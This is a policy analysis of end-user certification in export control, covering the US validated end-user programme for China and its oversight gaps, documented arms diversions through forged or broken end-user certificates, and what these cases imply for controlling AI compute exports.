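# Trusted end-user certification for dual-use technology: how it works, how it fails, and what that means for AI compute

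## What it means to certify a buyer

End-user certification is a method of export control in which a government judges the buyer of a dangerous product, then relies wholly or partly on that judgement when goods are shipped. It applies to arms and to dual-use goods such as machine tools, industrial chemicals and computer chips, which have both civilian and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the goods, as opposed to a broker, reseller or shipper. Governments care about the end user because inspecting the goods alone reveals little about the danger, which depends on who owns them and how they are used. For example, a milling machine that cuts pump parts can also cut missile parts.

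Diversion means that goods go to a user, place or purpose the government did not authorise. Retransfer means passing goods to a third party after delivery, with or without the exporting state's consent. The two overlap only in part. Reselling a machine with written approval is retransfer but not diversion. If a buyer keeps the machine on the same factory floor but switches from making pumps to making missiles, that is diversion without retransfer. American arms rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), therefore provide for written approval of a change in end use as well as of a retransfer.

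### The ordinary licence

Governments usually control a dual-use sale by licensing it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. The seller applies for the license. Under BIS's *Part 748*, only a person in the United States may apply to export goods from the country, and the application must name every party to the transaction.

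The review then follows a timetable in BIS's *Part 750*. BIS has nine days to approve the application, return it, give notice that it intends to refuse, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If they disagree, a committee chair decides within another 14 days. A department that still objects can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The stages add up to 90 days, the legal limit. Some delays don't count toward it, such as time BIS spends waiting for an applicant's answers or time officials spend visiting the buyer before shipment. If the buyer or its government prevents such a visit, BIS weighs that in the decision.

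The seller's licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value, generally for four years. The seller may not transfer it to another company without BIS's approval and must tell the buyer in writing about any conditions. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. In the simplest case, one review covers one seller, one item and one buyer. A second American company that wants to sell the same machine to the same factory files its own application, and officials review the factory again.

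### Why governments approve the buyer instead

These checks take time. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says the agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 in an average of 62 days, which it presents as comfortably inside the 90-day limit. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares that figure with an average of 38 days in 2023 and blames the agency's current leadership and the loss of roughly a fifth of Commerce's staff. But most of the slowdown came earlier than the letter implies, since BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days. Some waits can also be much longer than the average. Exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported much longer times than the official 38 days, though the sample leaned towards semiconductor sales, which are among the most sensitive.

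Much of this work covers buyers whom officials already know. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that the first five companies Commerce approved under its 2007 programme for China had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with that country the year before. Commerce expected that approving such buyers once, and letting sellers ship to them without individual licences, would reduce applications, make trade easier and give staff time to study lesser-known buyers. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) repeats the point about fewer applications, contrasting a single general authorisation with "multiple individual export licenses".

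The first two benefits follow almost automatically if sellers use the new route, but the security benefit also depends on officials using the time saved to study unknown buyers more closely. A Commerce director told GAO that the department had finite resources and more applications every year, so the hours saved might only maintain the existing level of scrutiny of unknown buyers. The official who chaired the committee that approves buyers was similarly unsure that more licence-free trade would lead to more inspections of everyone else.

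### Three families of certificate

Validated end-user (VEU) status is the purest case of approving a buyer. The US government approves a named foreign buyer to receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. Before the first delivery, the buyer certifies to the exporter how it will use the goods and that it will comply with the scheme. The main obligations also fall on the buyer. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, in the text of November 2024, lets it use the goods at its own approved facilities or consume them in use, and pass them on only as BIS authorises. Exporters and buyers must open their records to American officials on request and accept on-site reviews. By contrast, Commerce issues an ordinary licence to the exporter. Relying on the buyer can make enforcement harder, because American courts can easily reach a seller in Ohio but often not a factory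 abroad, and the most obvious penalty for the factory is losing its VEU status.

For some chemicals, a government signs the end-use certificate. Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that industry also uses in large quantities. The US regulation *§ 745.2 End-Use Certificate reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention* bars American exporters from sending these chemicals to a country outside the treaty without a certificate from that country's government, which the exporter obtains through the consignee, the party receiving the shipment. The certificate must name the end users, their addresses, the quantities and the specific uses. It must also promise that the treaty permits those uses and that nobody will transfer the chemicals to other users or put them to other uses. The exporter must send BIS a copy no later than seven days after export, so BIS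 may first see the certificate after the goods have shipped. One certificate can cover many shipments to the same consignee. The section doesn't give American officials a right to inspect the end user, and the exporter still needs any licence the sale requires.

Several parties sign an arms end-use agreement. The agreement is usually an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, for what, and under which limits on passing them on. The State Department's *DSP-83 Supporting Statement* confirms that the department must receive the American version, form DSP-83, for exports of significant military equipment and classified articles. The exporter signs as applicant, alongside the foreign end user and any foreign consignee. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the foreign parties agree not to "reexport, resell or otherwise dispose of" the equipment outside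 the named country, or to any other person, without the department's written approval.

The State Department checks arms buyers through a programme called Blue Lantern, with visits before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable results, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials pick many of those cases because something looked odd, so the share does not represent the arms trade as a whole.

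### One machine tool, four working parts

Each of these schemes combines some or all of four parts: admission of the buyer, a written promise, checks after delivery, and withdrawal. An imaginary sale shows what each part does. An American company makes a computer-controlled milling machine accurate enough for missile components. A pump manufacturer abroad wants to buy several over the coming years and applies for VEU status.

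**Admission.** The application goes to the End-User Review Committee, which includes State, Defense, Energy and Commerce. Its members consider the pump maker's record of civilian work, its compliance with American export rules, its ties to other companies and its willingness to accept inspectors, and they may ask for a visit first. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit, so any one department can keep the pump maker out. The committee judges past conduct, and much of its information comes from the applicant's own papers. If the file omits a hidden owner or a military customer, the members vote on an inaccurate picture of the company. They can also reject a sound buyer, but that mistake does less harm because a buyer without VEU status can still receive goods under ordinary licences.

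The pump maker certifies in writing that the machines will stay at its named plant, do civilian work, and go to nobody else without permission. This promise makes later misconduct a breach that officials can prove and prevents the buyer from claiming it did not know the limits, though it cannot physically keep the machines in place. It fails if the signature is false or the signatory has no authority over the plant. It can also fail if the wording is too vague. An inspector can check a street address and a list of products, but "industrial use" leaves little to test.

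A post-shipment check is an inspection after delivery to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as promised. Some months after the pump maker receives its machine, an official may visit to compare the serial number with the shipping record and look at what is on the cutting bed. BIS completed 1,786 of these checks in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 checks before shipment. There were 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so most licensed sales probably never receive a visit. The most likely failure in the pump maker's case is therefore that nobody comes, though its government may also keep the inspectors out. Even a completed visit confirms only where the machine is that day and gives less evidence of what it made in earlier weeks.

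**Withdrawal.** If the official finds missile components, the committee can remove the pump maker by majority vote. This is an easier test than the one for admission, and no single department can protect a buyer the others want to drop. Removal ends licence-free deliveries, including machines still on order, but doesn't affect machines already delivered. Under an ordinary licence, BIS can order a shipment back while it is in transit, but after delivery officials have to find another way to recover the goods. The committee also needs evidence before it can act, so a scheme with poor checks will remove buyers late.

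### Three kinds of failure

If the official arrives and the machine is gone, any of three things could have happened, and each calls for a different remedy.

The committee may have admitted the wrong buyer. In that case the pump maker was supplying a missile programme from the beginning, and its civilian business was either a sideline or a front. Better investigation before approval could have prevented this, but rewording the promise would not have helped much.

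A sound buyer can also change after it is certified. Suppose a pump maker was honest when it applied, and the committee was right to admit it. Two years later an arms manufacturer bought the company, or civilian orders dried up and the managers took military work. Even a thorough initial review could not have found a change that had not yet happened. The VEU rule treats the application as a continuing statement, so the buyer must promptly report any material change to BIS, but this relies on the party that has changed to report itself. Ordinary licensing gives some protection, though largely incidental, because licences expire and each new sale brings a new look at the buyer. VEU status, according to GAO's comparison of the two systems, remains valid indefinitely unless the government revokes it. A scheme that gives up repeated reviews therefore needs another way to detect changes in the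 buyer.

The last possibility is that the goods left a buyer who is still trustworthy, because a thief took the machine or an employee sold it without the owners' knowledge. The company's record, ownership and intentions are still as the committee found them, so studying them again would turn up nothing. The safeguards against this failure are physical: inventories, site security, and inspectors who count machines.

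The distinction matters most when certification is withdrawn. Withdrawal cuts off the party responsible if the buyer deceived the committee or has since switched to military work. But if the buyer's machine was stolen, withdrawal punishes the company best placed to help trace it, and gives other honest buyers a reason not to report their own losses.

Advanced AI chips raise the same problem, since the same chips can be used for a commercial or a military model. A government that allows their export to a data center abroad has to trust the operator for years afterwards. The operator can also change who uses the chips without moving them, by renting them out over a network. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, therefore requires a licence when a data center abroad starts, after delivery, to supply significant computing power to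 companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

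## How China's validated end-users were chosen and reviewed

The End-User Review Committee dates from June 2007, when the United States opened the VEU programme with China as the only eligible country. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created the programme as a concession alongside tighter controls. The rule required exporters to get a licence for about 20 further groups of products, including lasers and aircraft engines, if they knew the Chinese buyer would put them to a military use. BIS received 57 public comments on its proposal, and a few of them predicted the programme's problems quite accurately.

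### The application and the vote

A Chinese buyer could apply for validated end-user status itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf. The US government could also nominate a company, which was free to decline. The application had to give all the company's addresses in China (a post office box was not enough) and list each item it wanted, with technical specifications and the intended use. It also had to describe the company's owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate tie to a government or military organisation. Someone with legal authority to bind the company then signed the promise to comply.

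Commerce reviewed each application first, in what GAO describes as a four-part review. Officials confirmed the ownership structure and the compliance plan, looked for adverse enforcement information, checked whether the items suited the applicant's business, and had the intelligence agencies vet everyone named in the application. The committee then had 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers.

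The rule listed factors for the committee to consider, including China's own export controls and the company's relationships with other firms, but it gave them no weights and made none of them disqualifying. One factor was originally a record of exclusively "civil" activities. A later BIS text uses "appropriate" instead of "civil", which gives the committee more discretion.

The committee did not visit any of the first five companies before voting on them. Commerce officials told GAO that the members already knew the companies from their long licensing histories.

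### What approval permitted

In an October 2007 rule, BIS published the names of the first five companies, the items they could receive and their sites. Any exporter with an order for a listed item could then ship it immediately, according to BIS's *Validated End-User Program*. The programme excluded goods controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons, and the listed items had to fit the buyer's business, so a chemical factory could not receive chip-making equipment. Commerce also sent each company a confidential advisory opinion with further conditions, which could include screening its own customers or limiting the kinds of chips it made with the equipment.

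Unlike an ordinary licence, the published VEU list set no maximum quantity or value, and exporters reported shipments only once a year, by 15 February for the previous calendar year. A delivery in early January could therefore go more than 13 months without appearing in an annual report. Commerce could consult customs declarations in the meantime, and BIS's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012) added a requirement to give notice of shipments.

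Commerce told GAO it would review each company's file every six months, using public data, the company's own reports and intelligence. A second review, also every six months, would start six months after the first delivery and add shipping data. If something in the files worried the committee, it could then order an on-site review but was not required to. Only the on-site review could establish where a machine was.

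### Two approved companies and their relatives

The first five validated end-users were Applied Materials China, the Chinese facilities of National Semiconductor, the chipmaker SMIC, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and BHA Aerocomposite Parts. Three months later the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposes the spread of weapons technology, argued that the last two should have been rejected. Its report *In China We Trust?* (2008) relied mostly on public material such as company websites, trade-fair directories and court papers.

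Shanghai Huahong Group was the controlling shareholder of Hua Hong NEC, which ran a chip foundry. China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state conglomerate that made military equipment and consumer electronics, owned most of the group and ran it. CEC also owned a trading company, CEIEC, which the State Department had sanctioned in December 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. Another CEC subsidiary, CESEC, helped design and operate the Chinese army's telecommunications networks, according to the Defense Department. American prosecutors alleged that CESEC had sold Iraq more than $27 million of telecommunications equipment in breach of international sanctions.

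BHA made composite aircraft parts. Boeing and Hexcel, an American maker of aerospace materials, each owned 40 percent of it, and the state-owned China Aviation Industry Corporation I (AVIC I) owned 20 percent, according to the journalist Steven Weisman's *Some China firms avoid U.S. technology transfer licenses* (2008). AVIC I built fighters and nuclear-capable bombers. It also owned half of CATIC, an import-export company then under American sanctions over proliferation to Iran.

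The case against Hua Hong NEC is stronger than the case against BHA, because CEC could direct Hua Hong NEC through its chain of majority holdings, whereas AVIC I held only a fifth of BHA. The Wisconsin Project tried to strengthen the case against BHA by citing its American owners' export records. Boeing had agreed to pay $15 million over unlicensed exports of navigation sensors to China, and Hexcel had paid $203,400 to settle 22 alleged violations. Three of those involved carbon fabric sent to China in 2002, a product Hexcel could now ship to BHA without a licence. These cases give reason to doubt how carefully the American owners followed export rules, but they are not evidence that BHA would hand goods to AVIC I.

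Mario Mancuso, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, rejected the argument. In a February 2008 speech that The Washington Times (2008) quotes, he called it a "leap of logic" and described the companies' ties to sanctioned firms as "very, very attenuated". He said the committee did look at corporate affiliations, had used classified as well as public information, and had approved all five companies unanimously. Boeing and Hexcel told Weisman they were confident BHA had no ties to the Chinese military. That is hard to reconcile with AVIC I's share unless by "ties" they meant something narrower than ownership.

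"Attenuated" describes BHA's position fairly but Hua Hong NEC's poorly. Outsiders cannot settle the rest of the dispute with the public evidence. The Wisconsin Project documented who owned whom, which is weak evidence of how the two companies behaved, and Commerce vouched for their behaviour without publishing its evidence.

### Approving a subsidiary, trusting a parent

The dispute exposed a weakness in the programme's design. The committee approved a named company at listed addresses, and the rule required a signed promise from that company but not from its parent. But a majority owner can replace the managers who made the promise. A subsidiary's clean record shows how it behaved under its owner's past instructions, and the owner can issue new ones.

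Sister companies add to the danger because they may have a use for the goods. Several CEC subsidiaries made radar or military communications equipment, and the Wisconsin Project notes that much the same technology produces civilian and military chips. If Hua Hong NEC's equipment had moved to one of these subsidiaries, Hua Hong NEC might have lost its VEU status, but CEC would have kept the equipment.

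The application covered parent companies, so the committee had information about them, but the rule did not specify how much concerns about a parent should count against an otherwise suitable subsidiary. The Wisconsin Project wanted to automatically exclude any company with a whole or part owner whose group made military products that could benefit from the listed goods. It also wanted to exclude automatically any company with an owner whose group the US government had punished for improper export behaviour in the past five years.

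These exclusions would have kept out Hua Hong NEC and BHA, but they are very broad. Read literally, the first would rule out any Chinese subsidiary of Boeing, because Boeing builds American fighters. Mancuso objected that nobody could trade in China without dealing with some government affiliate. If he was right, strict rules on parent companies would leave few local companies to approve. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, told Weisman that companies above suspicion could in principle be found, but in December 2008 he told The Washington Times that national security would be better served without the programme.

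### GAO looks at the inspections

GAO studied the programme from October 2007 to September 2008 at the request of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Its auditors analysed six years of licensing data and interviewed officials at the four departments on the review committee. In Beijing and Shanghai, they also met China's commerce ministry and the three companies approved for chip-making equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, SMIC and Hua Hong NEC. The study covers how Commerce supervised approved companies and does not assess the Wisconsin Project's claims about ownership.

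The main problem with reviews was getting access to the companies. American officials already visited some Chinese buyers under a classified 2004 understanding between the two governments, but BIS said in its 2007 rule that VEU reviews were "separate and distinct" from those visits. Commenters had warned that China's commerce ministry would refuse to allow checks on approved companies. BIS answered that it would keep explaining the programme to the Chinese government and encourage it to cooperate. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, the ministry barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control inspections without its permission. It also asked the US Commerce Department to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed terms for visits.

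Commerce relied instead on the 2004 understanding, which applied only where the buyer had obtained an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry for the shipment. BIS had told commenters in 2007 that VEU shipments would not need these statements, but in April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. This made the programme less attractive, and one company told GAO that some of its suppliers were staying with ordinary licences to avoid the extra paperwork. Commerce asked to make one visit under these terms, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated a new agreement.

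The US government was not ready either. Commerce did not circulate draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit until April 2008, ten months after creating the programme, and the departments had still not agreed on them in September. Commerce also had no specific procedures for conducting a VEU review, and its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors that it was unclear how one would work.

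Few goods had moved under the programme by June 2008. Only one of the three semiconductor companies had received anything, and the programme carried about 6 percent of American exports of chip-making equipment to China. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed a slump in the industry. The low volume limited the possible harm, but it also meant that the programme had hardly been tested.

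GAO recommended suspending the programme until Commerce had both an agreement with China on VEU visits and procedures for carrying them out. Commerce replied that GAO's basic premise was wrong because the 2004 understanding covered "all export control-related inspections in China", and that a new agreement was needed only to spare companies cumbersome paperwork. It also said that general procedures for checks already existed and that officials had to tailor each review to the company. Commerce asked GAO to stop calling the companies "trusted", since they had passed a rigorous screening. GAO pointed out that Commerce officials used the word themselves, including before Congress.

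Commerce's argument about access had some merit, because a Chinese official had told the auditors that the ministry would accept visits on the 2004 terms. In its title, GAO replaced the draft's claim that Commerce "lacks the ability" to ensure proper use with the softer claim that problems "may limit" that ability. But GAO kept its recommendation, which I think the evidence supports.

The 2004 route was a poor replacement for licensing because it worked only if buyers volunteered for statements that the programme did not require.

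Three months later Commerce was close to doing what GAO had asked. The Washington Times obtained a draft regulation suspending the programme, and an unnamed Commerce official told the paper that the department would fix or end it before the Bush administration left office in January. According to the draft, the five companies were not to blame. In BIS's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), published the same day, Mancuso said officials had recently carried out checks in China under the older framework. He maintained that the lack of VEU procedures posed no security risk, but confirmed that suspending the programme was an option because the lack of an agreement reduced its benefits to trade. The two governments then reached a deal, according to a news report that the China Defense Blog (2009) reposted on 13 January, and the programme survived.

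### A warehouse in Beijing and a factory in Dalian

The ownership problem arose again in April 2009, when BIS approved Aviza Technology China to receive goods at five locations. The Wisconsin Project's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program* traced one of these, a Beijing warehouse, to CIES. CIES had been a wholly owned subsidiary of CEIEC, the CEC trading company, which had come off the American sanctions list four months before the approval.

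CIES said it had left the group in a 2005 restructuring and now belonged to nine private shareholders. The Wisconsin Project found at least 70 shipments to the United States in 2008 under the company's old name, which included "CEIEC". Outdated paperwork could explain the name, but it is harder to explain why CIES shared an address with CEIEC and its defence electronics department. This does not prove that CEIEC controlled the warehouse, but it shows that a review of the applicant and its parents can miss a risk, because the doubtful party here owned a building where the goods would be stored.

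A factory in Dalian shows that an approval can outlast a change of owner. BIS still called the plant Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) when removing it from the list in 2025, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities Owned by Samsung* (2025) describes it as owned by the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix. SK hynix had its own approved subsidiary in China, so American officials already knew of the new parent. Still, an exporter reading the list would have seen the former owner's name and could not have told whether the committee had examined the new owner.

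### Risk or actual diversion

The public record of the China programme shows a risk of diversion but no proven case. The Wisconsin Project described what CEC or AVIC I might do with the goods, and GAO described gaps in supervision, but neither reported any misuse by an approved company. BIS removed three companies in December 2024, but Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) attributes this to the companies' own requests or their inability to keep meeting the requirements.

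This record is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly anyone checked. Commerce would not let GAO publish the number of post-shipment checks in China because it said the figure would help violators.

The one proven diversion in the Wisconsin Project's 2008 report happened in the 1990s, under ordinary licences. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had sold machine tools to China for an approved civilian project, and several turned up at an AVIC factory that made fighters and cruise missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reproduces part of Commerce's investigation. In 2001 a CATIC subsidiary received a $1 million criminal fine for false and misleading statements in the case. Licensing had failed to stop a diversion within the corporate group that later owned part of BHA. But the diversion was discovered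 through conditions attached to the licence, and the VEU programme removed the need for such licences.

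## Arms end-user certificates: forged, misused and broken promises

The arms trade has many proven diversions to study, whereas the China programme had none. Weapons carry serial numbers, and ammunition crates carry lot numbers. Investigators who find them on a battlefield can copy the numbers and ask the manufacturing country's government whom it sold the items to. That government can then look up what the buyer promised in the end-user certificate.

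### What the buyer signs

An arms exporter usually has to show its government an end-user certificate to get a licence. Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compared the certificate contents recommended by the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

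| Clause | What the signer states | Standing in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Names and addresses of the exporter and the end user, and the country of final destination | Essential in all three |
| Goods | Type and characteristics, or a reference to the contract | Essential in all three |
| Quantity | Number of items, their value, or both | Essential in all three |
| End use | What the goods are for and, where appropriate, a promise not to use them for anything else | Essential in all three |
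| Signature | Name and position of the signatory, and the date | Essential in all three |
| Retransfer | A promise not to re-export the goods | Optional in all three |
| Delivery | A promise to confirm arrival if the exporting state asks | Optional in all three |
| Movement within the country | A promise not to move the goods to another place in the buyer's own country | Optional, Wassenaar only |
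| Inspection | Consent to checks on site | Optional, Wassenaar only |

Most of the essential clauses in an end-user certificate describe the sale, so a licensing officer can check them before anything ships. They also tie the certificate to one transaction. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce a 2005 certificate, supposedly from Equatorial Guinea's security ministry, that does not name the exporter, so an official could not tell which sale it was meant to support.

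Of the essential clauses, only the promise about end use restricts the buyer after delivery. A ban on retransfer is optional, and its wording varies. Often it allows retransfer if the exporting state consents. *Weapons of the Islamic State*, a 2017 report by the weapons-tracing organisation Conflict Armament Research, describes a strict version. In July 2014 the Saudi defence ministry promised Bulgaria that it would not re-export, lend or rent a consignment of rockets without written permission. A right of inspection is rarer still, and without one the exporting state has to take the buyer's word for where the weapons are.

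### National forms and the Arms Trade Treaty

States don't even agree on who should write the certificate. Sweden prints its own forms on banknote paper, has the customer complete them, and gets a signed copy back through its embassy in the buying country, but most exporting states accept whatever document the importing government issues. In some countries the law lists the papers an exporter must submit, while in others officials decide case by case.

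Practice is loosest when the buyer is a private company. An import certificate, in which the importing country's government confirms that a company intends to import the goods, may then replace a government's end-user certificate. Bromley and Griffiths found no agreed standards for these documents, even within the EU. In early 2005 the Bosnian authorities received a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 assault rifles, of which 4,272 went to Switzerland. EU peacekeepers in Bosnia reported that 11,960 rifles went to Iraqi government forces on Swiss import certificates. The broker says somebody else used the papers without his knowledge. Swiss rules required importers to report unused certificates, but the Swiss authorities heard of the cancellation only after the deadline, when the shipments to Iraq were over.

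*A menu of options to enhance the common understanding of end use/r control systems*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes from past cases that such national differences make diversion easier. An officer who has never seen a genuine certificate from Chad can't easily recognise a false one. The UN Secretary-General called for standard certificates in 2008, but the United States replied that brokers could forge those too, and that countries needed inspections before and after shipment. That is a fair objection to relying on a standard form alone, but a weaker one to having the form at all, since inspectors also need to know what the buyer promised.

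The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires an exporting state to assess the risk of diversion and consider measures to reduce it (Article 11). The article mentions certificates and assurances as measures that states may use, but does not prescribe their contents. Article 8 requires importing states to have a way to supply relevant information on request, which may include end-user documents. A state party that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", but the treaty largely leaves the choice of measures to that state. Marsh (2019) argues in *Preventing Diversion* that the treaty covers diversion both during a transfer and after it.

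Exporting states have been slow to check that end-user certificates are honoured. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a Geneva research project, found that ten leading exporters underused delivery confirmations and largely neglected to monitor end use. The United States does more than most, through Blue Lantern and a parallel programme, Golden Sentry. The EU adopted a common set of features for small-arms certificates in 2021, as reported in WorldECR's *New EU approach to end-user certificates ‘will reduce risk of SALW diversion’* (2021). Four years later, *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) still described these controls as having "underutilized potential".

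### A forged order from Panama

In autumn 2001 the Nicaraguan army released about 3,000 AK-47 rifles, believing they were being sold to the Panamanian police. They went instead to the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a right-wing paramilitary army. According to a chronology from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, the ship that carried them, the *Otterloo*, reached Nicaragua on 26 October and left on 3 November, supposedly for the Panamanian port of Colón. Two days later it was unloading in Turbo, Colombia, at the premises of a company called Banadex. UNODC lists 5 million cartridges on board, while Envío's *Nicaragua Briefs* (2003) gives 2.5 million.

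Nicaragua, Panama and Colombia asked the Organization of American States (OAS) to investigate. The investigators found that brokers who said they were buying for the Panamanian National Police had produced a police purchase order, which was meant to double as the end-user certificate. Somebody had made it from a blank form and forged the signatures. This account comes from *The Mechanics and Beauties of Gunrunning* (Leroy, 2014), a student paper based largely on the OAS report.

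Authentication failed. Anyone who contacted the Panamanian police directly, rather than through the brokers, could have found out at once whether they had ordered 3,000 rifles. The document was also the wrong kind, because a purchase order records what a customer wants to buy, and even a genuine one need not contain any promise about resale. Confirmation of delivery would also have exposed the fraud, but only after the AUC had the rifles.

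The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Colombia* (2002), a declassified American digest, reports that the AUC had arranged several shipments since 1996 using false certificates, front companies and corrupt officers, and that such deals had replaced the regional black market as its main source of arms. UN News (2002) describes a similar failure in West Africa, where UN experts obtained false Nigerian certificates in the name of a nonexistent company. The cargo papers listed Nigeria as the destination, but the arms went to Liberia.

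### A genuine certificate from Burkina Faso

Liberia had also obtained weapons under a genuine certificate. The Security Council had placed the country under an arms embargo in 1992, and by the late 1990s its president, Charles Taylor, was supplying the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army in neighbouring Sierra Leone. A panel of experts reconstructed one of Liberia's own supply lines in a report for the United Nations (2000).

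The head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard signed an end-user certificate dated 10 February 1999. It authorised a company in Gibraltar to buy weapons for the sole use of Burkina Faso's defence ministry and named the country as their final destination. Ukraine then licensed its state-owned arms exporter, Ukrspetsexport, to make the sale. On 13 March, 68 tons of weapons and ammunition, including anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles, landed in Ouagadougou, the capital.

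Three days later a jet carrying some of these weapons left for Liberia. It belonged to a business partner of Taylor's and had served as Taylor's presidential aircraft. Its luxury fittings left little room for cargo, so it made repeated trips until the end of the month. Burkina Faso denied re-exporting anything and showed the panel some weapons that it said came from the shipment, but the panel concluded that most of the shipment had gone to Liberia within days.

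Authentication would not have helped here, because officials in Ouagadougou would have confirmed everything on the certificate. Ukraine needed to ask whether the promise was believable. It was public knowledge that the West African states, including Burkina Faso, had agreed to a moratorium on importing small arms, which took effect on 1 November 1998, only three months before the date on the certificate. The order also included missiles and came through a company in Gibraltar. These facts do not prove bad faith, but together they gave Ukraine good reason to investigate further.

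The panel did not accuse Ukraine of a blatant violation but found that it had lacked restraint and diligence, according to McMahon (2001), who reported on the Security Council's debate for Radio Free Europe. Ukraine's position was awkward because the state both licensed the sale and owned the seller. The sale went ahead because the certificate looked complete, though closer questions might have stopped it.

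An inspection would have had to happen very quickly to stop the weapons from leaving Burkina Faso. A visit in April would have found most of them gone, though that finding would have helped in judging the country's next application.

### The US Army's signature

In the Syrian war, the buyer was the United States, which had a large, lawful army and signed genuine certificates. Conflict Armament Research examined more than 40,000 items that forces fighting Islamic State had recovered from the group between 2014 and 2017, and asked governments to trace many of them. Bulgaria and Romania replied that they had sold some of the weapons to the US Army. In most of these cases, the United States had signed a certificate naming itself as the sole end user and promising not to retransfer the weapons without the supplier's consent. It then passed them on without notifying the suppliers.

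In the fastest case, an anti-tank missile that Bulgaria exported to the US Army on 12 December 2015 reached Islamic State fighters in Ramadi within 59 days. Iraqi police had recovered its launch tube from them by 9 February 2016.

In another case, Islamic State probably obtained some US Army rockets through Syrian rebels. Romania delivered 9,252 anti-armour rockets to the US Army on 4 December 2014. In late June 2016, Islamic State captured a crate of rockets from the New Syrian Army, a rebel group that the United States had armed and trained. The crate had a lot number from the Romanian delivery. Iraqi forces recovered rockets from the same lot near Fallujah at about the same time, so those had probably reached Islamic State earlier.

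The evidence that the rockets were retransferred to Syrian rebels is partly circumstantial, because the United States did not answer the tracing requests. It includes rockets with matching lot numbers in rebel hands and the absence of similar weapons from Iraqi government stocks. Whoever received the rockets, the United States needed consent to transfer them, because it had named itself as the only end user on the certificate. The United States asks its own buyers for much the same promise on form DSP-83.

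Saudi Arabia did much the same. Bulgaria shipped the rockets covered by the strict Saudi certificate in December 2014, and Iraqi police recovered one from Islamic State during the battle for Ramadi, which ended in February 2016.

Both governments broke their promises by supplying the rebels, but neither meant to arm Islamic State. Islamic State got the weapons by capturing them or absorbing rebel groups, though Conflict Armament Research could not rule out more direct supply. The consent clause exists because weapons can pass from a new recipient to someone else. If Washington had asked for consent, Romania could have judged for itself whether a small rebel force could keep hold of thousands of rockets.

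The retransfers explain only part of Islamic State's arsenal. More than 60 percent of its weapons were made before 1990, and it had taken large stocks from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. New supplies mattered most for ammunition. Nearly 40 percent of the anti-armour rockets it used in Iraq dated from 2014 or later, and EU countries had made almost a fifth of those. Some of these rockets may have reached the group by routes that involved neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia.

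### Heckler & Koch and the four Mexican states

A ban on re-export does not control where weapons go within the buyer's country. Between 2006 and 2009 the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold thousands of G36 assault rifles to Mexico, whose defence ministry buys weapons centrally and distributes them to police forces. German officials did not want the rifles to go to Chiapas, Chihuahua, Guerrero or Jalisco because of human rights abuses there. The certificates submitted with the licence applications therefore named other states.

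Thousands of the rifles reached the four states anyway. Local police had some of them in Iguala, Guerrero, where 43 students disappeared in September 2014.

In February 2019 the Stuttgart Regional Court gave two former employees suspended sentences and acquitted three other defendants. It also ordered the company to give up about €3.7 million from the sales. The court had to decide whether the certificates formed part of the export licences. If they did, the licences would not have covered rifles delivered to Guerrero.

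The court held that they did not. It based the convictions instead on the company's use of certificates with false destinations to obtain the licences. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the main points of the judgment in March 2021.

This protects honest exporters, who can't control what a foreign ministry does with rifles after delivery and shouldn't be criminally liable for it. But it also means that a prosecutor has to show deception at the time of the application, and evidence that the rifles ended up in the wrong state isn't enough. A licensing authority that wants the destination to bind the exporter would do better to write it into the licence itself, and to require a promise about movement within the country, which only the Wassenaar list includes.

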